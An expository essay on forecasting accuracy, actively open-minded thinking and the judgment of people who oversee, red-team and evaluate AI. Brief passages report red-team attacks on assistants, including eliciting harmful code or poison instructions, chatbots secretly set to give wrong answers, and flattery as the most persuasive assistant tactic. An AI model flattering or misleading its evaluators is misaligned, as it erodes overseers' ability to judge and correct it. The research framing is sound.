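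One question, released in November 2011, asked whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 2012. He did. Suppose Maria had said there was a 90% chance of this and Tom had said 60%:

Maria: (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.02

Tom: (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32

If Assad had fallen, Maria would have scored 1.62 and Tom 0.72. Confident mistakes raise the score so much that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by reporting 70% and 0.50 by exaggerating to 90%.

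Forecasters could change their answers at any time, and the project averaged their scores over the days a question was open. If Tom had moved to 95% halfway through, he would have scored 0.005 for the second half and about 0.16 overall. Researchers also compared each score with other people's scores on the same question, so nobody gained by choosing easy questions.

A Brier score measures accuracy, so a forecaster can score badly because of a bias such as wishful thinking or because they know little about a subject such as Syria. The score also combines calibration with discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If 30% of the events in a tournament happen, someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that most forecasters were fairly well calibrated and that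 the best ones stood out mainly for their discrimination.

### Open-mindedness and gathering information

Before the tournament results came out, there was some evidence that people who endorse AOT make better estimates. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) reports three online studies that compared AOT with three other self-reported traits: enjoyment of hard thinking, perseverance, and a preference for the best option over one that is good enough.

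In the first study, 183 people saw collections of objects, such as 47 balls in four colours, for four seconds at a time. They could look as often as they liked, and averaged about six looks. They then said which kind of object was most common and gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number. People with higher AOT scores looked more often and were more accurate on both questions. Neither the other three traits nor the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) predicted accuracy. AOT's own contribution was small, explaining about 3% of the variation in correct choices and 8% of the variation in how often the ranges were right.

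The second study gave 220 people the same task but fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight. AOT no longer predicted accuracy, and neither did any other trait. High scorers in the first study therefore seem to have done better because they gathered more information, not because they used it better.

In the third study, 200 people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unnamed past season. Before each prediction they could ask for up to ten facts, such as a team's recent record, and they asked for about two on average. People with high AOT scores asked for more. They were right more often in the six games the favourite won, but tended to do slightly worse in the four the underdog won (p = 0.07).

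Dividing the games this way makes AOT look more useful than it was. Most of the facts supported picking the favourite, so people who relied on those facts were bound to do well when favourites won and badly when favourites lost. Someone who picked the favourite every time would have got six games right, while the average participant got 5.65.

AOT therefore predicted accuracy in two of the three studies, and only when people could choose how much information to gather and that information was good. Careless answers may again explain some of this, since participants earned 50 cents each and anyone rushing to finish would have taken few looks at the information.

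### What predicted accuracy in the tournament

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, provide a much larger test. They analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events in the tournament's first two years. Everyone had at least a bachelor's degree, had taken about two hours of tests and had made at least 30 predictions. The analysis excluded the superforecasters, but including them did not change the results.

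The researchers had randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. The training taught forecasters to look at how often similar events had happened in the past and to watch for wishful thinking, confirmation bias and hindsight bias. Because assignment was random, the table's figures for teamwork and training reflect their effects on accuracy. The other figures are correlations and could have other causes. Positive numbers mean greater accuracy.

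| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy | Coefficient in the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Time spent on each question | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| AOT | 0.10 | 0.07 |

(The paper's text also gives a correlation of 0.59 between political knowledge and accuracy, but its own table shows that this is the correlation between two knowledge tests.)

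The joint model estimates what each predictor adds to the others. AOT is narrowly significant in it (p = 0.03). In a simpler model with only ability, knowledge, AOT, training and teamwork, ability and knowledge predicted accuracy, but AOT did not reliably do so. The comparison slightly disadvantages AOT, because the joint model corrects ability and knowledge for measurement error but uses the raw AOT score.

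Even so, a correlation of 0.10 means that only about 53% of the people in the top half on AOT would also be in the top half on accuracy. Measurement error explains little of this weakness. Internal consistency was 0.65 for the AOT questionnaire and 0.88 for the accuracy scores, so correcting for the error in both would raise the correlation to about 0.13.

Another possible explanation is that volunteers for a forecasting tournament already approve of open-mindedness. They averaged 5.9 out of 7 on the AOT scale, which left little room for differences between them. If this were the main problem, AOT should predict accuracy better among people less interested in forecasting. But in a later American government tournament that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, AOT correlated with accuracy at 0.15 among volunteers and 0.00 among paid online workers. A short numeracy test correlated with accuracy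 at 0.28 among the same workers, so their accuracy was not simply too noisy to predict.

The best predictor in the table was how often people updated their forecasts. When Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast on a question, this relationship disappeared, while the others remained strong. Frequent updaters apparently did better because they kept up with events, not because their first forecasts were better.

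People who said that beliefs should change with the evidence changed their own forecasts only slightly more often than others did. AOT had a correlation of just 0.05 with both the frequency of updating and the time spent on each question. Counting updates is a crude measure of open-mindedness, since someone can update often while noticing only the news that suits them. But open-mindedness does little for a forecaster who never returns to a question.

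This seems to conflict with Haran and colleagues' finding that high scorers gather more information. Effort may explain the difference. Clicking for another fact takes seconds, but keeping dozens of forecasts up to date takes months, and approving of updating may not be enough to sustain it.

Intelligence also mattered less as the tournament went on. Scores on a test of visual patterns correlated with accuracy at 0.22 for the first 50 questions and 0.10 for the last 50. This is consistent with practice helping less able forecasters catch up, although they all had above-average ability to begin with.

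### Does accuracy last?

Choosing people for their accuracy seems worthwhile because accuracy was not mostly luck. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when each person had answered only about 15. The two groups remained more than half a standard deviation apart in accuracy over the rest of the two years.

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by AI Impacts, reports two other often-quoted figures from Tetlock's popular book *Superforecasting*: accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. The research that Atanasov and Himmelstein review gives lower correlations. Forecasters' leaderboard ranks correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. In the project's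 prediction markets, where people traded on the outcomes instead of stating probabilities, the corresponding correlations were 0.25 and 0.18.

These studies may have covered different forecasters or scored them differently. The period also matters. When Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly divided each person's questions into two halves, accuracy on one half correlated with accuracy on the other at 0.74. Both halves covered the same months, so the forecaster was equally busy and keen for both. A year later, some people will have lost interest or taken a more demanding job. Anyone choosing forecasters now for next year's questions should expect a correlation nearer 0.45 than 0.74, which is still far higher than the correlation for any questionnaire.

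### Were superforecasters found or made?

In the tournament's second year, the superforecasters' averaged forecasts beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year. Tetlock and colleagues report that the superforecasters did not regress towards the mean at all. The experts consulted about the project's plan to create elite teams had disagreed about how they would do. Some thought the superforecasters had been lucky and would soon fall back towards the average, or that the title would make them overconfident. Others expected them to do well again, reasoning that past performance and intelligence are the best predictors of future performance.

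Selection alone can hardly explain this result. If accuracy follows a bell curve, people in the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.45 between seasons, they should average only about 1.1 above it the following year (0.45 × 2.4), because part of their first result was luck. Even with a correlation of 0.65, only about a quarter of them should make the top 2% again, not 70%. Keeping the title may have been easier than winning it. Otherwise, superforecasters must be unusually consistent, or something after their selection made them better.

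The elite teams may help explain the superforecasters' success. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, their members were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. The random assignment shows that working in an ordinary team also improved accuracy, and a team of excellent forecasters might well help more. Being called a superforecaster may also have motivated people to work harder. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) gives four reasons for their success: their abilities and ways of thinking, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and a stimulating environment. It describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created".

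The effects of selection and elite teams are hard to separate because the project put its top performers into elite teams without keeping some out for comparison. Tetlock and colleagues ask how well superforecasters would have done without the label, and how well ordinary forecasters would have done with it. One way to separate the effects would be to randomly assign half of the top 4% to elite teams. The other half would show what selection achieves without the teams.

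The project's overall success is easier to break down, though only roughly. Tetlock and colleagues attribute an advantage of about 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to teams and prediction markets. Better statistical methods for combining forecasts added another 35%. One of these methods moves the group's average closer to 0% or 100%, because the average tends to be too cautious when each person has only part of the evidence.

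### Track records, habits and self-descriptions

Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many possible ways to identify good forecasters, using 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who had worked alone. They measured each person's accuracy and forecasting habits on half of that person's questions, then checked how well these predicted accuracy on the other half. Test and questionnaire scores were not based on the forecasting questions.

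| Measure | Correlation with accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| First forecasts close to the group's consensus | 0.52 |
| Updating in small steps | 0.45 |
| Updating often | 0.32 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.27 |
| Confident first forecasts | 0.15 |
| AOT | 0.10 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Being a "fox" | 0.08 |
| Having an advanced degree | about 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |
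| Conscientiousness | −0.13 |

Given the number of people who answered, the figures for AOT, political knowledge and being a fox are too small to rule out chance with much confidence.

The researchers then entered most of these measures into a statistical model that drops any predictor that adds too little to the rest. Without past accuracy, the model kept closeness to the consensus, confidence, both updating habits and, with very little weight, intelligence. With past accuracy included, it dropped intelligence too. It never kept AOT, political knowledge, education or self-rated expertise.

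Closeness to the consensus helps identify good forecasters because the average of many forecasts is usually better than most of the forecasts in it. Organisers can measure it before they know any outcomes, which is useful when questions take years to resolve. But relying on it could lead them to reject someone who is right when everybody else is wrong.

People's ratings of their own expertise were consistent, correlating at 0.97 between one half of the questions and the other, but were unrelated to their accuracy. Bias blind spot scores showed a similar pattern.

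In Tetlock's earlier study of 284 political experts, published in 2005, foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs, with a correlation of about 0.3. The finding became famous but did not replicate in the Good Judgment Project. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that once a measure is well known, people learn which answer makes them look good. The experts also differed from the project's volunteers in other ways, so the measure might still work for specialists. When Atanasov informally asked 30 Twitter users which of four measures best predicted accuracy, 40% chose AOT, and fewer than 20% chose the correct answer, the size of people's updates.

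Tests of performance have predicted forecasting accuracy better than self-descriptions have. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study of 75 forecasters in which scores on an 18-item test of logical consistency in probability judgments correlated with accuracy at 0.50. In other research, people who were more willing to skip questions that had no correct answer also made more accurate forecasts (a correlation of 0.46). Skipping such a question shows intellectual humility in practice, since people have to notice that they don't know something. These are individual results from fairly new tests, so the true correlations may be lower.

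### How far does the skill transfer?

A forecaster who does well on one kind of political question usually does well on others. Mellers and colleagues found this pattern whether they grouped the tournament's questions by region, by format or by how long they stayed open. In each case, a single underlying skill accounted for much of the variation in people's accuracy.

Forecasting skill transfers less completely from one subject to another. In Tetlock's study of experts, scores within a person's specialty correlated with scores outside it at 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. Scores on short-range and long-range forecasts correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. AI Impacts quotes Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out, and cautions that results from geopolitical tournaments may not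 apply to technological progress. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the evidence outside geopolitics and economics as thin.

Superforecasters may also be less prone to the standard biases. Mellers said in a seminar, quoted by AI Impacts, that her team gave them many problems like those of Kahneman and Tversky. She said some superforecasters made the usual errors, but much less often than other people, and that superforecasters were more likely to combine base rates with the details of a case. Mellers worked closely with them, but her quoted remarks include no figures, and intelligence could explain much of the difference.

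It also provides little evidence about myside bias. A tournament discourages that bias by publishing scores, and many of its questions are about countries where the forecasters have no personal stake. Tetlock and colleagues think such competition encourages people to criticise their own views instead of justifying them. Someone who reasons impartially about the Syrian government in a tournament could still argue unfairly about gun control.

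Forecasting AI progress is also difficult because there may be few similar past events from which to estimate a base rate. Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting and has worked with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters and might be the wrong tool for forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that AI forecasters were now close to top human performance. He thinks his first claim was probably true at the time, but he no longer doubts that models can reason through such questions. His change of mind is a good example of updating on evidence, and it shows how quickly a skilled forecaster's assessment of AI can go out of date.

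### Professional forecasters and AI

The evidence now favours de Neufville's revised view. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

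The gap had been much wider a year earlier:

| Season | Professionals' lead over the best bots, points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.3 |

Four of the ten human professionals beat every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

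Another comparison gives a similar result, but its human benchmark is weaker. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. However, the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable with time. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed human score. The company grew out of the original project and has an interest in the superforecasters' reputation, but its objection is reasonable. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, in which people and bots forecast during the same season.

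Selecting by results also mattered for the bots. When Metaculus averaged the forecasts of the best ten bots, they trailed the professionals by 0.3 points per question. Averaging all 274 bots widened the gap to 12.1 points. Some of the top ten were probably lucky that season, as some first-year superforecasters must have been, so the same ten might do a little worse on new questions.

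## What predicts good judgment in people who supervise and test AI?

Unlike forecasters, people who supervise and test AI systems often don't find out whether they were right. They do roughly three jobs, each with its own typical mistakes. An overseer monitors a system and can overrule it, and may approve a bad output or block a good one. A red-teamer tries to make a system fail, for example by getting it to give dangerous instructions, and may look only where they expect weaknesses. An evaluator judges a system's answers, abilities or risks, and may favour fluent writing, conclusions they like or a verdict that suits their employer.

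No published study seems to have asked people who supervise or test AI how much they value rationality and then checked the quality of their work. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which students, online workers or military cadets received advice from AI. Some also measured related traits, such as enjoyment of hard thinking and trust in AI.

### Deferring too much and overruling too much

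Automation bias means relying on a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. The opposite mistake, rejecting correct output, can be just as serious. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines good reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

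People often overrule AI when they shouldn't. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials, but participants made the right choice on only 62% to 67%, depending on how much information accompanied the advice. They would have done better by accepting every recommendation. When they overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. More information helped because they accepted the advice more often, not because they got better at spotting errors.

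Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people reject a chatbot's right answers and follow its wrong ones. They gave people seven problems like those in the CRT, and gave some of them a chatbot they could consult or ignore. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 46% of problems right. Those with it got 71% right when its answer was right and 32% when its answer was wrong. When people consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

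The 80% figure probably overstates how much people deferred, since many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

In a third experiment, with 450 people, about half were paid for right answers and told after each problem whether their answer was correct. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot overruled it. The last column applies the discernment formula from the earlier headline study to these group averages, so higher numbers mean people were better at telling right advice from wrong.

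| Group | Overruled wrong advice | Overruled right advice | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 7% | 0.6 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |

Payment and feedback reduced both mistakes, though people still followed most of the wrong advice. People received the two together, so the experiment can't show which one helped.

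Feedback also seems to matter a lot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, a consistently accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, so people had not learned which assistants to trust. Many overseers also get no feedback on which of the outputs they approved were wrong.

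### Who resists wrong advice?

Researchers in this area have most often studied need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy hard thinking. Like AOT, it is self-reported. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which people who scored high on need for cognition relied less on wrong AI recommendations. Jones and colleagues also found that high scorers were best at resisting persuasion, though this helps only when the assistant is wrong.

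Shaw and Nave's results suggest that people who score high on need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, may do better mainly because they solve more problems themselves. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of need for cognition was associated with 86% higher odds of solving a problem when the chatbot's answer was wrong. High scorers also consulted the chatbot less. Among people who did consult it, need for cognition did not reliably predict who followed its wrong answers. In the second experiment, with 485 people, the trait did not reliably predict who followed the chatbot's advice in general. Solving problems without the chatbot is less useful for an overseer, whose job is to examine the system's output.

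Need for cognition does not even consistently predict using AI less. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), it did not predict how often people used AI on a set of tasks (p = 0.50), while a favourable attitude to AI did.

The evidence on intelligence is also mixed. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were 77% lower for each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence. In the second, intelligence did not predict whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

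Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor. In both experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot. In the first, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who said they trusted the AI more followed its advice more (*r* = 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (*r* = −0.29). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. People with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its mistakes, and so did people for whom making a correction took extra effort.

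A simple question about attitudes seems to work here. But Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the problems, so relying on the chatbot may have led people to report more trust in it. The relationship between attitudes and reliance also varies. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who thought more highly of AI asked for its advice more often but were not reliably more likely to follow it.

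Hiring people who distrust AI would not solve the problem either. Trust predicts how often people follow advice, which is different from how well they judge it. A distrustful overseer might catch more bad outputs but also block more good ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a system could cause a disaster, many false alarms may be acceptable.

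No experiment seems to have tested whether AOT scores predict how people handle AI advice. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) gave people an AOT scale, but alongside another self-report questionnaire, with items such as "I often check AI content to make sure it is correct and clear." Since AOT predicts performance on many bias tasks, it may well predict somewhat better use of a chatbot on similar puzzles. Expecting it to help someone check hundreds of an AI system's actions is a much bigger extrapolation.

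### Does knowing about AI help?

An employer might prefer overseers who understand AI. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such people are better at judging their own work with it. In the study, 246 Americans used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test, then estimated how many they had got right. On average, they estimated 16.5 but got 13.0. People who had worked without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5.

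Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more (*r* = 0.21), and a second study with 245 AI users found almost the same correlation (0.20). They scored no better on the problems. In the second study, their confidence was also a slightly worse guide to which of their answers were right (*r* = −0.21).

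The questionnaire recorded what people said they knew about AI, as Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore don't show that knowing about AI makes people overconfident. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may overrate their test scores too, much as people who claim to be less biased than others in one way tend to say the same about other biases. The correlations are also small. With a correlation of 0.21, about 57% of the people in the top half for claimed knowledge would be in the top half for overestimating their scores.

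The research also doesn't show that AI makes people overestimate themselves. In the second study, the 207 people who worked without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the AI users. Both groups could earn extra money for accurate estimates.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) studied students using a chatbot for a science task. The students' ratings of their own AI skills also did not predict how they managed the chatbot or how well they did, and neither did their ratings of how well they monitored their own thinking.

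AI advice can make people overconfident. Shaw and Nave's participants were 77% confident in their answers with the chatbot and 65% without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to misleading advice were less willing to admit ignorance. In its second study, their accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points, and raising the stakes did not reliably reduce the loss. An overseer who was rightly unsure before reading the AI's answer may therefore lose that doubt after reading it.

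### Expertise in the task

Knowing the subject seems to help more than claiming to know about AI. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 people from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer.

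In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

The paper suggests that military training and experience with AI may explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying the aircraft themselves. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but five practice rounds measure skill poorly. The groups also took part three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Neither people's background in AI, measured partly by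 a short knowledge quiz, nor their attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include trials where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Given the number of cadets and the design, about 524 of the easier trials should have involved AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. If the AI agreed with a cadet who was right, and the cadet kept the same answer, that would count as rejecting the AI's advice. We therefore can't tell from the study how often either group overruled the AI needlessly.

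*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, also suggests that expertise protects people from automation bias. It found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four without it had tested experts on tasks from their own field. The studies that did find automation bias among such experts had much weaker evidence for it than the rest. Many of the other participants were online workers with no stake in the task and a reason to hurry, so motivation may explain part of the difference.

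Expertise may protect people less as AI improves, because an expert who has approved many good outputs has little reason to check the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### Evaluators with strong beliefs

Evaluators sometimes have to judge answers on subjects they already have opinions about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. These judges decided whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, which is true but might sound wrong to someone who strongly supports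 masks.

In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. In others, two AI systems debated, one on each side. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after the sessions.

| Judges' beliefs | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63% → 56% | 64% → 71% |
| Sceptical | 59% → 64% | 62% → 69% |

Mainstream beliefs gave judges little advantage at the start and did not protect them from bad advice. When the single adviser argued against a judge's correct initial answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 40% of the time, compared with 61% for sceptical judges. The groups were small, so the difference may depend on who happened to take part, but it is still a reason to be wary of choosing evaluators for having the right opinions.

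Judges seem to have given way easily when a single adviser contradicted them, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist. Judges changed their answer 75% of the time when the adviser was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good arguments from bad to some extent. Hearing both sides helped, and this improvement didn't require less biased judges.

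The study grouped judges by their beliefs, not by how open-minded they said they were. Research on myside bias suggests that evaluators chosen for high scores on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) would be better at telling true answers from false ones, but no fairer to answers they dislike. That research used headlines and political arguments, so applying it to AI outputs is an extrapolation.

Evaluators may also respond to how an AI system treats them. Jones and colleagues analysed their participants' conversations and found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion. This is only a correlation, but an evaluator who chats with a system before rating it could be influenced in the same way. None of these experiments gave evaluators an employer with a stake in the result. Research on motivated reasoning makes it reasonable to expect such a stake to matter,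 but we can only guess how much it matters for AI evaluation.

Evaluators' backgrounds can affect their verdicts even when nobody is clearly biased. *STAR* (2024), a study of red teaming, had people label conversations in which a chatbot might have broken rules about hate speech or stereotypes. Annotators who belonged to the demographic group under discussion said the chatbot had probably or definitely broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, versus 40% for other annotators. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

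The annotators from the group may have recognised insults that others missed, or they may have been quicker to take offence. The ratings alone can't show which is true, because there is no independent answer to compare them with. For the same reason, an organisation can't treat agreement with the majority as proof of good judgment. If only a minority of annotators can recognise a certain insult, the most perceptive annotators will look like outliers.

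### Where red-teamers look

Background made less difference to finding failures than to labelling them. In *STAR*, red-teamers who belonged to the group they were asking about got the chatbot to break some rule in 41% of attempts, compared with 35% for others. They got it to break the specific rule they were targeting in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for others. Either difference could be due to chance. The researchers chose the topics, so these figures provide little evidence about whether people from different backgrounds would think of different attacks.

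An older study shows how much testers can miss when they choose their own targets. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) collected attacks on AI assistants from crowdworkers. The models had learned some programming, but the researchers saw no attempts to make them write harmful code, such as a program to knock a website offline. The researchers also tested the models informally and found successful types of attack that the crowdworkers had not tried.

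The researchers knew the models better than the crowdworkers did, which probably helped, but the study did not compare people with different kinds of expertise. Some crowdworkers produced attacks that only a specialist could assess, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers had the necessary knowledge. For example, a red-teamer might obtain instructions for making a poison but be unable to tell whether they would work.

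Whether AOT predicts the number or variety of flaws that red-teamers find is still untested. The trait seems relevant, since its scales ask whether people should search for reasons they might be wrong, but agreeing with that standard doesn't tell a person where to search. A red-teamer could want to find every flaw, yet try a hundred versions of the same trick and never think of asking for code. The forecasting tournament gives another reason for doubt, because people who strongly agreed that beliefs should change with the evidence updated their own forecasts hardly more often than anyone else. The 2022 study suggests giving red-teamers a list of attack types to work through, an approach that doesn't depend on personality. A list can only include kinds of failure that someone has already thought of, so red-teamers would still need time to explore beyond it.

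## How could overseers, red-teamers and evaluators be chosen?

European law will soon require many organisations to appoint overseers, but it gives them little guidance on whom to choose. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems, including many that screen job applicants. Its human oversight rules, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, apply mainly to providers, the companies that develop the systems. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware of" automation bias.

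Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't define competence or require a test of judgment, and it doesn't cover the hiring of red-teamers or evaluators. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric. Being aware of a bias may achieve little by itself, since philosophers who said they knew the standard framing problems were no less susceptible to framing.

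The oversight rules do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. Deployers therefore have a year or more to decide what competence means. One appealing option is to advertise for open-minded people who care about the truth and to screen applicants with a questionnaire.

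### When a job depends on the answers

Most participants in the studies so far had nothing to gain from a high score on a questionnaire. Job applicants have a job to gain, and some of them fake their answers, deliberately describing themselves too favourably. The evidence for this comes mainly from personality tests. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) combined 33 studies and found that applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness, but only 0.13 higher on openness.

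The small difference for openness is not very reassuring, because it is an average across all kinds of jobs. The pattern changed for certain jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants adjust their answers to what they think the employer wants. If an advertisement asks for open-mindedness, applicants will probably exaggerate theirs.

Applicants might also really be more conscientious than other people. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) avoided this problem by combining 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as real applicants and once with little at stake. Scores were still moderately higher when a job depended on them, by 0.59 standard deviations for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion, according to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026).

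If everyone exaggerated equally, the ranking of applicants would stay the same, but even a small minority of fakers can matter a lot when an employer hires only the highest scorers. Suppose one applicant in five exaggerates by a full standard deviation and the rest answer honestly. If scores otherwise follow the same bell curve in both groups, and the employer hires the top 10%, the exaggerators will get about 55% of the jobs.

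Faking makes personality tests less useful but not worthless. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues) compared 80 pairs of samples, each with one honest sample and one with a reason to fake. The tests' validity (their correlation with outcomes such as job performance) was 64% to 72% as high in the samples with a reason to fake. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues) found a larger drop in validity in matched studies, from 0.27 to 0.12, and a smaller one in unmatched studies, from 0.17 to 0.13.

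AOT scales are probably at least as easy to fake. Applicants for evaluator roles can guess the right response to "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong." *What If Applicants Knew?* found that a very brief explanation of how a personality test was scored increased faking in an experiment with 187 management assistants who imagined they were applying for a job. The AOT scales and their scoring are available online. In *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test*, Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues warn that people can answer these scales to make a good impression and that scores are often inflated.

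*What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* describes how faking also pushes scores towards the maximum, where the test can no longer distinguish between people. The volunteers in the forecasting tournament already scored high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) without a job at stake, so applicants' scores have little room to go higher.

Humility questionnaires have the same weakness, and someone who lacks intellectual humility could also get a high score while answering honestly. *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale* (Westbrook, 2021) notes researchers' concern that such people may not know they lack it.

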